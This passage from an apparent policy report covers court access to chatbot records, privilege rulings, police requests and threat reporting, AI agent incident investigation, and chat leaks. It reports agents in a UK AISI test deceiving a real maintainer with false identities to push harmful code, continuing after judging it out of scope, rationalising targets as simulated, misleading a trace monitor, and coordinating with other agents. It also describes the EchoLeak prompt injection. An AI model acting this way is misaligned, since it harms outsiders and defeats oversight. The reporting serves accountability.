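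Corley's remark that nobody had asserted a privacy interest carries limited weight, because some people who might have one could not easily assert it. Van Rootselaar is dead, and she killed two of her closest relatives. Her chats may also mention classmates or others who don't know they appear in them. The decision still looks right, because the conversations are the main evidence of what OpenAI's product did before eight people died, and OpenAI is asking for secrecy as the defendant. Judges can remove bystanders' names without sealing the whole record.

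OpenAI is also in a dispute with British Columbia's privacy commissioner, who is investigating the company in connection with the shooting. The commissioner's office asked it for information and then ordered it to produce certain documents. OpenAI has asked the province's Supreme Court to review that demand, according to The Canadian Press' *OpenAI challenging B.C. privacy order for details of Tumbler Ridge shooting* (2026). OpenAI was therefore resisting the province's privacy regulator while citing the province's privacy law in California as a reason to keep the chats from the public. Both positions keep records in OpenAI's hands, but they don't strictly contradict each other, since a company can doubt a regulator's powers and still have duties to its users.

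### What the Stored Communications Act would change

The Stored Communications Act generally forbids companies that carry or store messages for the public from disclosing the contents of those messages. Private litigants can't override this by subpoenaing the company, so they usually have to demand an opponent's emails from the opponent. The government can get the contents from the company, typically with a warrant.

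It is unclear whether the Stored Communications Act of 1986 protects ChatGPT conversations. The act covers "remote computing" services, which store or process data that customers send them, and ChatGPT processes what people type. But the act protects that data only if the company holds it solely to provide storage or processing and may not look at it to provide other services. A company that trains its models on chats, as OpenAI does unless the user opts out, may fall outside this protection.

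Corley held only that OpenAI had failed to show that the act covers a chatbot, so another company, or OpenAI with a fuller argument, could still argue that it does.

If courts conclude that the act doesn't apply, people suing over a chatbot will find it easier to get evidence, but so will a user's opponents. A husband in a divorce could subpoena OpenAI directly for his wife's chats. The company's current rules make this slow. In its instructions for civil cases, OpenAI (2026) requires a subpoena that comes from or passes through a California court. It warns that a name, telephone number or IP address may not be enough to find an account. It also says it will notify the user where it can, and may object if the husband hasn't first tried to get the chats from his wife through the court. But OpenAI can change these rules, and it can't ignore a valid court order.

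### Chats about a legal case

Some conversations are off limits even to a court. Attorney-client privilege protects confidential communications between a client and a lawyer to get or give legal advice. The work product doctrine protects material that people prepare for a lawsuit, so that one side can't simply take the other's thinking. On 10 February 2026, two federal judges, one in New York and one in Michigan, reached opposite results on whether either rule covers conversations with a chatbot.

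The New York defendant, Bradley Heppner, was a company executive whom prosecutors accused of defrauding investors of more than $150 million. After learning he was the target of the investigation, he used Claude to write reports on his defence strategy and later shared them with his lawyers. FBI agents found about 31 documents recording his exchanges with Claude when they searched his home. His lawyers claimed privilege, and prosecutors agreed not to read the documents until the judge had ruled.

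In *United States v. Heppner*, Rakoff (2026) gave three reasons why attorney-client privilege did not apply. First, Claude is not a lawyer. Second, the conversations were not confidential, because Anthropic had told users in its privacy policy that it collected their chats, used them for training and might disclose them to third parties, including regulators. Third, Heppner had not used Claude to get legal advice from a lawyer. Rakoff thought this third reason was less clear-cut, since Heppner said he meant to talk to his lawyers, but they had not told him to use Claude. Sharing the reports with his lawyers afterwards could not make the reports privileged.

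The work product claim failed because Heppner had acted on his own. Rakoff reasoned that the doctrine exists to protect lawyers' thinking, and these documents neither came from Heppner's lawyers nor reflected their strategy at the time. If the lawyers had told him to use Claude, it might arguably have counted as their agent, as an accountant does when helping a lawyer understand a client's finances.

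In the Michigan case, Sohyon Warner represented herself in an employment lawsuit against the fuel-pump maker Gilbarco. Gilbarco demanded everything about her use of AI tools in the lawsuit. Patti (2026), in *Warner v. Gilbarco, Inc*, refused the demand because it came too late, the material was marginally relevant at best, and the work product doctrine would have protected it anyway. Patti added that the company's "preoccupation with Plaintiff's use of AI needs to abate".

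The cases differ partly because Warner was acting as her own lawyer, so her preparation was also her side's legal work. They also involve different rules about sharing. A client usually loses attorney-client privilege by sharing the communication with any outsider, but a party loses work product protection only by showing the material to an opponent or sharing it in a way likely to let an opponent get it. Typing something into ChatGPT did neither, and Patti described such programs as "tools, not persons".

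The judges disagree about whether typing something into a chatbot counts as telling someone else. Rakoff held that Heppner gave up any privilege in what his lawyers had told him by sharing it with Claude and Anthropic, as if he had told another person. In Patti's view, someone who uses ChatGPT to organise their notes has not told anyone. Rakoff's reasoning about privacy policies could also apply too widely. Email and online storage companies reserve similar rights to disclose data, but courts don't normally treat a client's email to a lawyer as public for that reason. In *AI and Privilege After United States v. Heppner*, Curl and Kshirsagar (2026) call the ruling flawed and warn that it threatens the access to legal services that AI tools can offer. They ask whether a defendant who needs an AI translator to talk to a lawyer would lose the privilege too.

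Later decisions have tended to protect people without lawyers. In *Morgan v. V2X* in March, a federal court in Colorado held that a self-represented litigant's AI documents were work product, according to Bean Kinney's *AI Discovery After Heppner*. The National Law Review reports that the judge distinguished Heppner's case because it was criminal and the defendant had acted apart from his lawyer, which cannot happen when one person is both party and advocate.

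None of this protects a chat just because it is intimate. Patti's order kept Warner's use of ChatGPT from Gilbarco, but it also required her to sign releases for records from her doctor and therapists. A person who asks a chatbot about depression and later sues an employer for emotional distress can expect the employer to ask for that conversation.

### Proposals for an "AI privilege"

Altman wants the law to go further. In June 2025, soon after the order to preserve deleted chats, he wrote on X that society needed "something like 'AI privilege'" and that talking to an AI should be like talking to a lawyer or a doctor. That November the historian Nils Gilman argued in The New York Times for an "A.I. interaction privilege", with exceptions for threats and crimes. The argument for such a privilege is that people already ask chatbots for advice they would once have sought from a professional,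 often because they can't afford one, and may not ask for help if they fear that a court will read their questions.

The law professor Ira Robbins opposes the idea in *Against an AI Privilege*, an essay that Rakoff quotes. Robbins argues that recognised privileges depend on "a trusting human relationship" with, for example, a licensed professional who owes duties to the client and can face discipline. No such relationship exists with a chatbot. Unlike a doctor, a chatbot has no licence to lose if its advice harms someone.

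A privilege could also protect the company. Professional privileges belong to the client or patient, who can waive them. If an AI privilege worked the same way, Adam Raine's parents could presumably waive it for his estate and use his chats against OpenAI. The families in Tumbler Ridge could not waive it, because it would have belonged to the person who killed their relatives. OpenAI could then have invoked her privilege to withhold the conversations. The news organisations would have needed waivers from millions of users, leaving OpenAI as the only party able to say how people use ChatGPT.

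These problems come from applying a privilege to every lawsuit. A narrower privilege could stop an opponent or a prosecutor from using a person's chats against that person, with exceptions for serious threats. This would help the employee with depression and the wife in the divorce. The privilege would not apply when someone sues an AI company over what its chatbot said, so OpenAI could not use it to withhold chats in such a suit, though courts would still need to protect the user's identity. Extending the existing privileges to people who use AI in order to consult a lawyer would be an even smaller change, and Rakoff's comment about agents already suggests it.

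### Police requests

US investigators' three main tools are subpoenas, court orders and search warrants. Prosecutors can often issue a subpoena without a judge's approval. Some court orders require a judge to find specific facts suggesting that the records matter to an investigation. A search warrant requires a judge to find probable cause, the strictest of these tests.

OpenAI asks US agencies for a warrant or its equivalent before it discloses what people wrote, according to its policy on government requests (OpenAI, 2026). A subpoena can be enough for other data, such as account details. The request must identify the account and the period. OpenAI tells the user before disclosing anything, unless the law forbids notice or there is an exceptional reason not to give it, such as danger to someone. Irish law governs requests about users in the European Economic Area and Switzerland, and foreign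 police usually have to go through their own government.

Police can also ask OpenAI to preserve an account's data for 90 days while they seek a warrant, and can renew the request for another 90. This matters most for chats the user has deleted.

The warrant rule for content may depend more on company policy than it appears to. If the Stored Communications Act doesn't cover chatbots, users would have to rely on the Fourth Amendment, which restricts government searches. Courts have applied it to stored email, but Stein's January order, as Rakoff quotes it, suggests that users lack substantial privacy interests in conversations they "voluntarily disclosed" to a company. The People-First Chatbot Act would require a warrant for the chats it covers.

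Both companies publish how many requests they receive. The figures below come from OpenAI's reports for late 2024 and late 2025, its *Trust & transparency* page and a report by Anthropic. The number in brackets, where the company gives one, is how many requests led it to disclose data.

| Company and period | Requests for content | Requests for other data | Emergency requests |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, July–December 2024 | 13 (10) | 57 (43) | 1 (1) |
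| OpenAI, July–December 2025 | 75 (62) | 224 (146) | 10 (1) |
| OpenAI, January–June 2026 | 146 | 620 | 28 |
| Anthropic, July–December 2025 | 2 (2) | 20 (7) | 0 |

Requests to OpenAI for content rose elevenfold between the second half of 2024 and the first half of 2026, but they remain rare for a service with hundreds of millions of users. In the second half of 2025, the company disclosed content from 84 accounts. Only one of ten emergency requests in that period led to disclosure, so the company seems to examine them closely.

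These figures understate how often police read people's chats, because they leave out conversations that investigators get from sources other than the company. For example, the FBI took Heppner's exchanges with Claude from his home under a search warrant, so the search would not appear in Anthropic's count. OpenAI's promise to notify users doesn't help in such a case, because the company may never learn of the search.

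### When a company should report a conversation unasked

Companies give the authorities far more information through their own reports than in response to police requests. In the first half of 2026, OpenAI sent 126,597 reports to the National Center for Missing & Exploited Children, the US clearing house for child abuse reports, or about 160 for every government request it received. Anthropic sent 15,079 in the same period (Anthropic, 2026). US law requires companies to report apparent child sexual abuse material when they find it, but not to search for it.

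This works fairly well because much of the material is easy to recognise. About 84% of Anthropic's reports came from matching the hashes of uploaded files against those of known abuse images. A threat of violence in a conversation is much harder to judge, because a user who is writing a thriller, venting after an argument or planning a murder can use almost the same words.

No general federal law requires a chatbot company to report a threat, but the Stored Communications Act's emergency exception lets companies disclose messages when they believe in good faith that someone is in danger of death or serious injury. In August 2025, OpenAI said it might refer a case to the police if human reviewers saw an imminent threat of serious physical harm to others, but it was not referring self-harm cases, out of respect for users' privacy. It had banned Van Rootselaar's first account two months earlier.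 After the shooting, Altman wrote to the town that he was "deeply sorry" the company had not alerted the police.

California has required something similar of therapists since the *Tarasoff* decision in 1976. If a therapist concludes, or should conclude, that a patient poses a serious danger to someone, the therapist has to take reasonable steps to protect that person. But a therapist knows the patient and sees a few dozen people a week, while a chatbot company has to find a handful of dangerous people among an enormous number of users.

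Suppose 100 of a service's 100 million users are planning an attack, and its filter catches 90% of them while wrongly flagging 0.1% of everyone else. The filter would flag 90 attackers and about 100,000 harmless people. If the company reported them all, the police would have more than 1,000 false alarms for each real attacker, and some police visits would endanger people, such as those in a mental health crisis. Human reviewers therefore have to read the conversations to narrow the list.

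Companies should not have to report every flagged chat, but after Tumbler Ridge it is hard to defend leaving the decision entirely to them. A reasonable rule would require a report when a trained reviewer finds a credible threat of serious violence, especially if the user names a target, has a weapon or describes a plan. The rule should not require proof that an attack is imminent, because Van Rootselaar's attack came about eight months after the ban. When reviewers decide against a report, the company should record what they read and their reasons, so that others can later check whether the decision was reasonable.

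## What records do investigators need after an AI agent causes harm?

Courts and police mostly use a conversation transcript to establish what someone said or did. After an AI agent causes harm, an investigator also has to find out why it happened, so that the company can fix the cause. That usually takes more than a transcript, and the injured person may not have one.

### Three kinds of cause

Suppose the retailer's agent sends the $180 refund for the coffee machine to a stranger's card. Ezell and colleagues sort the possible causes into three groups, and investigators need different records for each.

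System factors come from how a company built the agent, including its training data, training methods, system prompt and scaffolding. The retailer's scaffolding might have pasted another customer's order into the text it sent to the model. To check this, an investigator needs logs from each component and a record of what the company changed before the mistake.

Contextual factors arise in the particular task. The customer may have written an ambiguous request, the order database may have been unavailable, or an email may have contained a prompt injection (hidden instructions meant to hijack the agent). The evidence is in the user's messages, the material the agent retrieved, and the state and error messages of its tools.

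Ezell and colleagues call the last group cognitive errors, a term that describes visible flaws in behaviour and doesn't imply that agents think like people. The agent misses or misreads an important input, picks a bad course of action, or carries out a good one badly. It may have overlooked the customer's card number, or read it correctly and put it in the wrong field. The reasoning trace and the tool calls are the best evidence of these errors, although a trace does not always reflect what produced the action.

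One incident can have causes from all three groups. If a hidden instruction in an email diverted the refund, the email is a contextual factor and the filter that let it through is a system factor. An investigator who has the transcript but not the retrieved email or the filter's log might blame the model alone.

### What nobody outside Microsoft could establish about EchoLeak

EchoLeak was a flaw in Microsoft 365 Copilot, an assistant that can read a user's email and files. In 2025, researchers at Aim Labs found that an attacker could make Copilot reveal private data by sending the user an email with hidden instructions. The user did not have to click on anything. Microsoft fixed the flaw after the researchers reported it.

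Ezell and colleagues could conclude from the public advisories that Copilot's scaffolding had failed to stop both the malicious input and the harmful output. They could not tell how the filters worked or which emails would get past them. Nor could they tell whether the model had mistaken the attacker's text for the user's request, or had recognised the difference but complied anyway. The first explanation would suggest a need for clearer labels showing where each piece of text comes from, while the second would suggest a problem with the model's training.

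To decide between them, investigators would need the email as Copilot received it, the intermediate prompts, the reasoning trace and the outputs. They would also need the documentation and change logs for Copilot's defences, including the patch. Without these, outsiders can't judge whether Microsoft removed the cause or only blocked one version of the attack.

Public incident databases rarely help investigators, because they rely on news articles and voluntary submissions. Ezell and colleagues therefore recommend a short report for wider circulation and a fuller record that the company keeps for investigators.

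| | In the incident report | Kept for investigators |
|---|---|---|
| Activity log | A redacted version, or only the parts that reveal nothing about the user | All inputs and outputs of the model and other components, with times and anonymised identifiers |
| System | Exact version, and settings such as temperature where they are not sensitive | Training and evaluation documents, and a change log for each version |
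| Tools | What each tool does and which services it reaches | What the agent did with each tool, and the tool's state before, during and after |

They suggest keeping complete logs for a default period and extending it when someone needs to investigate. Companies could keep logs longer from the start if an agent helps with financial decisions, can buy things through a user's accounts, or views material about weapons. This would cover a retailer's agent that can send money but not a chatbot that only gives opening hours.

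Companies have reasons to resist this advice. A detailed log can become evidence against the company that kept it, and Ezell and colleagues found no secure, dedicated system for companies to share such logs. A provider may also have nothing to share if it has a zero data retention agreement with a customer, so Ezell and colleagues suggest offering these agreements only to customers who meet strict criteria.

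### The UK AI Security Institute's July 2026 incident

The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced models, had unusually complete records when one of its own tests went wrong. It had given agents a security exercise on a simulated network, with internet access on and the developers' misuse filters off. UK AISI's *Incident Report* counts 19 unsanctioned actions against real people and organisations, in 10 of 122 runs. Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 took 17 of these actions and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol took two. In the most serious case, an agent tried to get harmful code into a public software project, using false identities to deceive the project's maintainer. The maintainer refused the code, and AISI found no resulting harm.

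AISI had transcripts of the runs, including the models' full reasoning traces, but no monitoring designed to catch this behaviour. The behaviour began on 25 July, and AISI noticed it on 28 July only because general security monitoring flagged unusual outgoing data. Staff stopped the runs within an hour, then searched all 122 runs using automated scans and expert readers. AISI has also scanned about 40,000 older transcripts for similar behaviour, according to iTnews' *Anthropic's Mythos 5 targeted real developers in UK cyber test*.

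The reasoning trace seemed to explain the worst case. Mythos 5 had called the people it targeted "personas", as if they were characters in the exercise. Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026), in *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour*, tested that explanation for AISI by replaying the run:

1. They stopped just before the agent submitted the code and condensed the run so far into a summary. AISI's system had done the same during the original test, because long tasks outgrow the amount of text a model can handle at once.
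2. They added facts to the summary, for example that the maintainer was a real person with no connection to the exercise.
3. They let the model continue for up to 50 turns. A simulator invented the results of its actions, so nothing reached the internet.
4. Separately, they asked the model whether continuing would harm a real person and whether it was within the scope of the exercise.

With about four added facts, Mythos 5 usually answered that the attack would be harmful and out of scope. It still went ahead in every sample, even with 16 added facts. When the researchers also added a section telling it not to attack, it continued in 3 of 25 samples. With so few samples, the underlying rate could plausibly be from about 3% to 31%.

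Someone who had only the original transcript could reasonably have blamed a misunderstanding. The replay makes that explanation much weaker, because better information changed the model's answers but hardly changed its actions. Järviniemi and colleagues also found that Mythos 5 often gave bad arguments for thinking the maintainer was simulated. For example, it inferred from a file for AI coding tools that the maintainer was an AI, although human programmers use such files too. Every clearly invalid argument they found favoured carrying on, which they describe as a form of "motivated reasoning".

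Investigators can learn more by replaying a full log than by asking a chatbot the same question again, because they can change one fact and see whether the behaviour changes. A replay requires the stored context, the same model version and a convincing simulation, which few outsiders could assemble. The result is also uncertain if the model suspects a test. In a wider set of 100 simulated scenarios, Mythos 5 tried to deliver harmful code to an outside target in 60% of runs and GPT-6 Astra in 32%. But in 89% of runs, Astra's reasoning included a statement that its tool results were fabricated, so its rate may be weaker evidence of what it would do on the real internet.

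### Who got to check the findings

Anthropic published *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) on 23 October 2026, the same day as AISI's account. It reports unsanctioned actions in 9 of the 43 Mythos 5 runs. AISI's total of ten includes one run that used GPT-5.6 Sol. According to Bot Mutiny's *Claude Mythos 5 Fake Identities in UK AISI Test* (2026), Anthropic called the conduct "a severe form of dishonesty".

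XenoSpectrum's *Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 Used Fake Accounts to Push Malicious Code* (2026) reports that Järviniemi and colleagues differ with Anthropic on why newer models behaved better. The researchers are not confident that better training explains the improvement, because greater awareness of being tested could also explain it. Anthropic's newer models suspected an alignment test much more often than Mythos 5, which raised the possibility in only 2% of runs. Anthropic, writing about separate incidents of its own, attributes a similar improvement to changes in training.

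AISI and Anthropic shared findings as they worked, so their agreement on other points is weaker confirmation than it seems. Both also had a stake in the findings, because Anthropic made the model and AISI had set up the test that let it reach real people. Only a few researchers at the two organisations could read the unredacted transcripts, while a larger group saw redacted ones. AISI's public report includes redacted excerpts. AISI is also giving the transcripts to METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, for an independent review.

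Preparing transcripts for an outside reviewer can reveal incidents that a company's own search missed, as happened at Anthropic. In July 2026 the company searched about 141,000 transcripts and disclosed three cases in which its models had gained unauthorised access to real systems during tests. While assembling transcripts for METR in August, it found a set missed by the first search that contained a fourth case. It then searched about 481 million transcripts, used Claude to review the 9.2 million that an initial scan had flagged, and found no others as severe.

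Anthropic also revised its July explanation that its models attacked real targets because they believed the targets were part of a simulation. It now thinks that the models' reasoning was biased towards that conclusion, and that it relied too heavily on what Claude said it believed. A monitor that read the reasoning traces would have missed one of these incidents, the Mythos 5 case, because the model's reasoning persuaded the monitor that the environment was simulated. Investigators therefore need the tool calls and their results as well as the trace. Anthropic published the transcript of the Mythos 5 case so that others could check its analysis.

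Whoever sets the scope of a review can limit its findings, even if they hand over every record within that scope. According to Fortune (2026), OpenAI asked METR and Redwood Research, another research organisation, to analyse its agents' attack on Hugging Face but to cover only 7 to 13 July. Many of the key events happened that week, but the reviewers could not look for earlier warning signs. Anthropic's agreement with METR covers transcripts from outside the incident period and lets employees share confidential information.

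### Finding out whose agent it was

The people targeted in AISI's test had no account with Anthropic and no transcript. They learned what had happened because AISI found the activity and worked with GitHub, which hosts the software project, to notify them. If a private user's agent had done the same, they might never have found out who ran it.

Organisations with their own server logs can reconstruct part of an attack. Hugging Face counted about 17,600 actions by OpenAI's agent, most of which failed, according to an earlier Fortune article (2026). Epoch AI's *AI agents attempted exploits on our website* describes how agents from another company's evaluation probed the research group's site and impersonated its staff in October 2026. But server logs don't normally identify the account behind an agent, and most individuals don't have any.

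Chocron and colleagues developed their method of planted markers, such as the invented return code, for this problem. The victim reports the agent to an authority that providers have agreed to deal with, such as the police or a platform's abuse team. The authority can secretly pick several markers from a large set and plant them at once. Each participating provider then ranks the sessions in the time window that contain enough of the markers, and either acts against an account itself or passes the result to the authority.

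In tests with conversations and security exercises, the researchers recovered every exact string that reached the model's input. Exact strings fail if the agent's owner rewords all incoming text, so the researchers also used traits that survive rewording, such as a caller's mood, topic and habits of speech. Few callers show the same five traits within the same few minutes, even if many share a single trait such as anger.

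The table gives results with five planted traits. "Targeted removal" means the owner knew every trait the authority might use and rewrote any that appeared.

| Setting | Traits needed for a match | Marked sessions found | After general rewording | After targeted removal | Unmarked sessions wrongly matched |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Web pages | 4 | 96.9% | 96.2% | 93.9% | 10.6% |
| Conversations | 3 | 96.4% | 83.1% | 19.2% | 1.5% |
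| Security exercises | 4 | 96.4% | 92.9% | 71.4% | 3.6% |

Even the lowest error rate produces many false matches at a large provider. If 100,000 unrelated conversations were active in the window, a 1.5% error rate would list 1,500 of them alongside the one investigators are looking for. When a match required six of nine traits, the method wrongly matched only 0.2%, or 200 in this example, but it found only 79% of the marked sessions. A provider should treat the list as leads and compare each session with what the victim saw before suspending anyone.

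An owner who knows the method could also discard any input that contains too many of the possible traits. At the stricter setting for conversations, this would also discard 84% of ordinary conversations, which would ruin most scams. These results come from synthetic conversations, stored web pages and purpose-built exercises, so error rates in a provider's live logs could differ. The marked web pages and security sessions were also longer than the unmarked ones, which may have made them easier to detect.

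The greatest limitation for many victims is that the agent must still be active when the authority plants the signals. Someone who discovers a scam after the money has gone is usually too late. An email that the victim sent to the agent might still work as a marker if it reached the model unchanged, because Chocron and colleagues' definition of an exact marker includes any long passage of the agent's input that is unique within the time window. Providers normally delete API logs after 30 days, so the victim would have less than a month to persuade an authority to ask the provider.

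### When several agents act together

Even a provider that identifies the right session may hold only part of the record. *Risks and controls for multi-agent systems* (Reid, O'Callaghan and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes systems that one organisation governs, systems that several organisations run under shared rules, and agents that meet on the open internet with no common authority. Agents that cross these boundaries can cause failures that fall outside any single organisation's controls.

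During UK AISI's test, one agent left public messages offering to collaborate with other agents on the same exercise and explaining how to reuse accounts it had created. Later agents found the accounts and used them. AISI could connect these events because it had the logs of all the runs. If the agents had belonged to different companies, one company would have had a record of its agent posting a message and another a record of its agent reading one, and the two companies might not have known about each other.

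The same can happen in an ordinary purchase. Suppose a customer's personal agent cancels an order for a coffee machine just as the retailer's agent charges for it, and a courier's agent then reports the machine as collected. Three companies have logs, each timestamped by its own clock. If two of the clocks differ by five seconds, the logs may not show whether the cancellation came before the charge. Each company can produce an accurate log that clears its own agent, and the customer still loses the money.

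A shared transaction number included in every message would let an investigator match the companies' logs. Software engineers already trace requests between programs this way. The number should be new for each transaction, since a permanent one would let companies track a person from shop to shop. The companies could also exchange signed hashes of their messages. A marketplace could require both for entry, but nobody can impose them on every agent on the open internet.

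### Who can demand the records

Incident-reporting laws mostly require a company to describe what happened, and only some let the authority see the underlying log.

| Rule | What triggers a report | First deadline | What the authority receives |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act, Article 73 | A serious incident with a high-risk system, such as a death, serious harm to health or property, or a breach of fundamental rights | Usually 15 days; 10 for a death; 2 for serious disruption of critical infrastructure | A report; the authority can also request automatically generated logs |
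| EU code of practice for general-purpose models | A serious incident involving one of the most capable models | 2 to 15 days, depending on the harm | A report with the chain of events and an analysis of the causes |
| California's SB 53 | A "critical safety incident", such as loss of control of a frontier model that causes death or injury | 15 days; 24 hours if people are in imminent danger | A short description |
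| New York's RAISE Act, from 1 January 2027 | A similar safety incident | 72 hours | A short description |

Article 73 also protects the evidence. After an incident, the provider must investigate, and until it has informed the authorities, it may not alter the system in a way that could affect a later evaluation of the causes. Otherwise, a company could patch the agent first and leave the regulator with a version that no longer fails. But the article applies only to high-risk systems, and the EU has postponed the main rules for those until at least December 2027, so it will probably have little effect before then.

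The code of practice covers the models that many agents run on, whatever the agents are used for. Ezell and colleagues noted that its third draft required a root cause analysis but did not specify what information the analysis should be based on. Under the final version of July 2025, companies are to provide the model outputs that led to the incident and the factors behind them, and to keep the related documents for at least five years. The European Commission's AI Office can also request documents and run its own evaluation of a model.

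The two state laws concern catastrophic risks and would not cover most of the harms people suffer from agents. They clearly don't cover a refund sent to the wrong card, and they probably don't cover a death after months of conversation with a chatbot, unless a regulator could call it a loss of control. Anyone can report an incident to California's Office of Emergency Services, but this doesn't entitle them to see the company's log or the company's report to the office. That report is exempt from the state's public records law.

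The US Federal Trade Commission (FTC) can compel companies to hand over documents and give testimony. CBS News reported in *FTC issues subpoenas to Anthropic and OpenAI over safety incidents* (2026) that the agency wanted records on safety incidents, safeguards and privacy policies. Axios reported in *The FTC is demanding Anthropic execs testify in expanding AI safety probe* (2026) that the agency later demanded testimony from Anthropic executives. The FTC generally has to keep such material confidential during an investigation, so an injured person can't simply ask for a copy.

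### What reaches the injured person

None of these rules gives the log to the person an agent harmed. AISI and Anthropic say they notified the people and organisations affected by their incidents, which is more than the state reporting laws require. But a notice contains only the company's account of what its agent did. In the EU, people can complain to a regulator under the AI Act and, once the high-risk rules apply, ask for an explanation of certain decisions about them, but neither right includes a copy of the log.

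Data protection law may help more, because people can use it without having an account. UK AISI reports that its agent researched the software project's maintainers, so the log should contain personal data about them. They could ask AISI for that data under the UK's version of the GDPR, though exemptions might apply and AISI would have to protect other people named in the log. Victims can't make such a request if they don't know whose agent it was. The EU's new product liability rules also let people who never used a product seek evidence from its maker, but only through a lawsuit. The families in Tumbler Ridge are also pursuing OpenAI through a lawsuit.

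When a company reports an incident that harmed an identifiable person, it should have to tell that person that a log exists, who holds it and when it will be deleted. It should also have to delay deletion long enough for them to bring a claim. This would cost the company little and would not expose anyone else's conversations. The company's own analysis could stay with the regulator, since staff may write less frankly if they expect an opponent's lawyer to read it. Aviation safety investigators face a similar problem.

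The log records what happened rather than what the company thinks about it, so the injured person, or an independent expert acting for them, should be able to see the part that concerns them. Some of the runs in Anthropic's incidents lasted more than 30 hours, but contesting a refund doesn't require the whole log. The customer whose $180 went to a stranger needs the tool call with the card number, the data the agent took the number from, and the payment company's confirmation.

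## What does keeping the records cost in privacy?

A log that helps an injured person prove a claim is usually stored with many conversations that nobody will ever dispute. The company may leak those conversations or let its staff read them, and users may say less once they know a record exists.

### What people tell a chatbot

Christakis compares two ways of asking about the same symptoms. On a search engine, someone types "symptoms headache nausea". On a chatbot, a man might write that he has had both for three weeks and is terrified, that he hasn't told his wife because her mother is ill, and that he can't afford a specialist until next month. Both reveal the topic, but the message also reveals details about his finances, his marriage and his mother-in-law's illness, and neither woman agreed to that. Voice modes can also record other people who happen to be in the room.

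Personal details also turn up when users aren't confiding anything. In *Trust No Bot* (2024), Mireshghallah and colleagues studied chats from people who got free access to a chatbot in return for letting researchers collect their conversations. Identifying details appeared in 48% of translation requests and 16% of code-editing requests. Someone who pastes in a relative's letter for translation also shares the relative's details.

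A reader can also infer things the user never wrote. In *Beyond Memorization*, Staab, Vero and colleagues (2023) gave language models the public comments of 520 Reddit users and asked for attributes such as location, age and income. The best model's first guess was right about 85% of the time. Zweifel-Keegan points out that chatbot applications may store such inferences along with the user's own words, in a numerical form that makes them hard to delete.

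### What the companies do with it

In February 2026 Christakis compared the policies, help pages and screens of ChatGPT, Gemini, Claude, Grok and DeepSeek. It covers what the companies say they may do, not what happens inside their systems. All five allowed some use of consumer chats to improve their products unless the user changed a setting or chose a special mode. On ChatGPT and Grok, a user who had opted out of training could still hand over a whole conversation by clicking thumbs up or thumbs down on one answer.

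On 9 February OpenAI began testing advertisements in ChatGPT for US adults on its free and cheapest paid plans. Personalisation was on by default, and past chats and stored memories could influence which advertisements a user saw.

Training on transcripts adds another risk, because a model may later repeat what it learned. Christakis cites an experiment in which researchers got Gemini 2.5 to reproduce 76.8% of the first Harry Potter novel. But they could start from the book's published text, while a stranger trying to extract a private chat has no published text to start from. Few documented cases exist of a mainstream chatbot repeating an identifiable user's conversation to someone else. Leaks and human readers have exposed far more conversations so far.

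### Do people hold back?

Surveys show that many people don't want sensitive chats stored, but many are willing to have them. Christakis cites a 2024 Consumer Reports survey in which 45% of Americans said chatbot companies should never store health information. In a Deloitte survey the same year, 62% of people who used generative AI said they would talk to a chatbot about their own health. A UK study found that 76% of participants lacked a basic understanding of the privacy risks, which may explain some of the gap. Christakis found no large representative survey of what users think happens to their chats.

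In *It's only a computer* (2014), Lucas, Gratch and colleagues had people answer personal questions from an animated interviewer on a screen. Participants who believed that software controlled the interviewer were less afraid to disclose things, and showed sadness more openly, than those who believed that a person did. If people confide in chatbots partly because they think nobody is listening, learning that human reviewers may read their conversations could make them more guarded.

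People also change what they look up when they suspect surveillance. Penney (2016) found that views of Wikipedia articles on terrorism-related subjects fell by 20% or more after Edward Snowden revealed in June 2013 that the US government was conducting mass surveillance. But the chatbot users whom Mireshghallah and colleagues studied disclosed a great deal even though they had agreed to have their chats collected. A news story or a lawsuit may affect people more than a consent notice they click through. None of these studies tested different retention periods for chatbot records, so nobody knows how much more candid people would be under a 30-day limit than under a two-year one.

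### How conversations have leaked

Several large exposures needed no skilled attack. *Fast Company* and *404 Media* reported on the ChatGPT links in the table, and *Forbes* reported on the Grok links. The security company Wiz found the DeepSeek database, and two independent researchers got into McHire, the system behind McDonald's recruitment chatbot. Tech Times UK's *AI Data Leak Exposes 22.7TB of Files, Including Private Chats* (2026) reports that Cybernews researchers found the files of 302.ai, a service offering access to many AI models.

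| Type | Service and date | Scale | What happened |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shared links in search results | ChatGPT, July 2025 | About 4,500 at first; a researcher later collected nearly 100,000 | Users had ticked a box that made a shared chat discoverable; OpenAI removed the option |
| Shared links in search results | Grok, August 2025 | More than 370,000 | The share button created a public page without warning users that search engines could list it |
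| Open database | DeepSeek, January 2025 | More than a million log entries, some with chat history | The company closed it after Wiz's warning |
| Weak password | McHire, June 2025 | Up to 64 million applicants' records | The researchers guessed "123456"; the supplier said no other outsider had got in |
| Open storage | 302.ai, October 2026 | 17.6 million files, including more than 144,000 chat logs | Nobody has confirmed malicious access |
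| Alleged theft | OmniGPT, February 2025 | 34 million lines of messages | A hacker claimed this and posted data online |

These figures count different things, so comparing them doesn't show which incidents were more harmful. For example, chat logs made up less than 1% of the exposed 302.ai files, but *302.ai Data Leak Exposes Private Chats and 17.6M Files* (Abdullahi, 2026) reports that the rest included business documents.

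Deleting old chats sooner would have reduced the damage from the open databases. It would have helped less with the links, which users had created themselves, than a clear warning and an expiry date on each link. The 302.ai files also included customer support logs about sex dolls. The customers in those logs may never have heard of 302.ai, and so would have had no reason to ask it to delete anything.

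### Who reads the chats

Every company in Christakis's comparison reserves the right to let people read conversations. Only Google warned users plainly not to type anything they wouldn't want a reviewer to see. OpenAI disclosed the practice mainly in policies and help pages.

Cox (2026) reports in *Inside ‘Project Lily’*, based on leaked documents and real prompts, that hundreds of OpenAI contractors read users' conversations with ChatGPT. They summarise what each user wants, then rate several possible answers. This work is meant to improve ChatGPT, for instance by making it less flattering, and is separate from safety reviews. Contractors don't see usernames, but some tasks include a summary of ChatGPT's stored memories about the user, which can mention where the person lives. In some of the prompts, users ask ChatGPT not to share what they write.

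OpenAI told Cox that it first filters personal information out of the conversations, but it acknowledges that the filter can miss unusual identifiers and ambiguous references. Anthropic confirmed that it also uses human review to improve its models.

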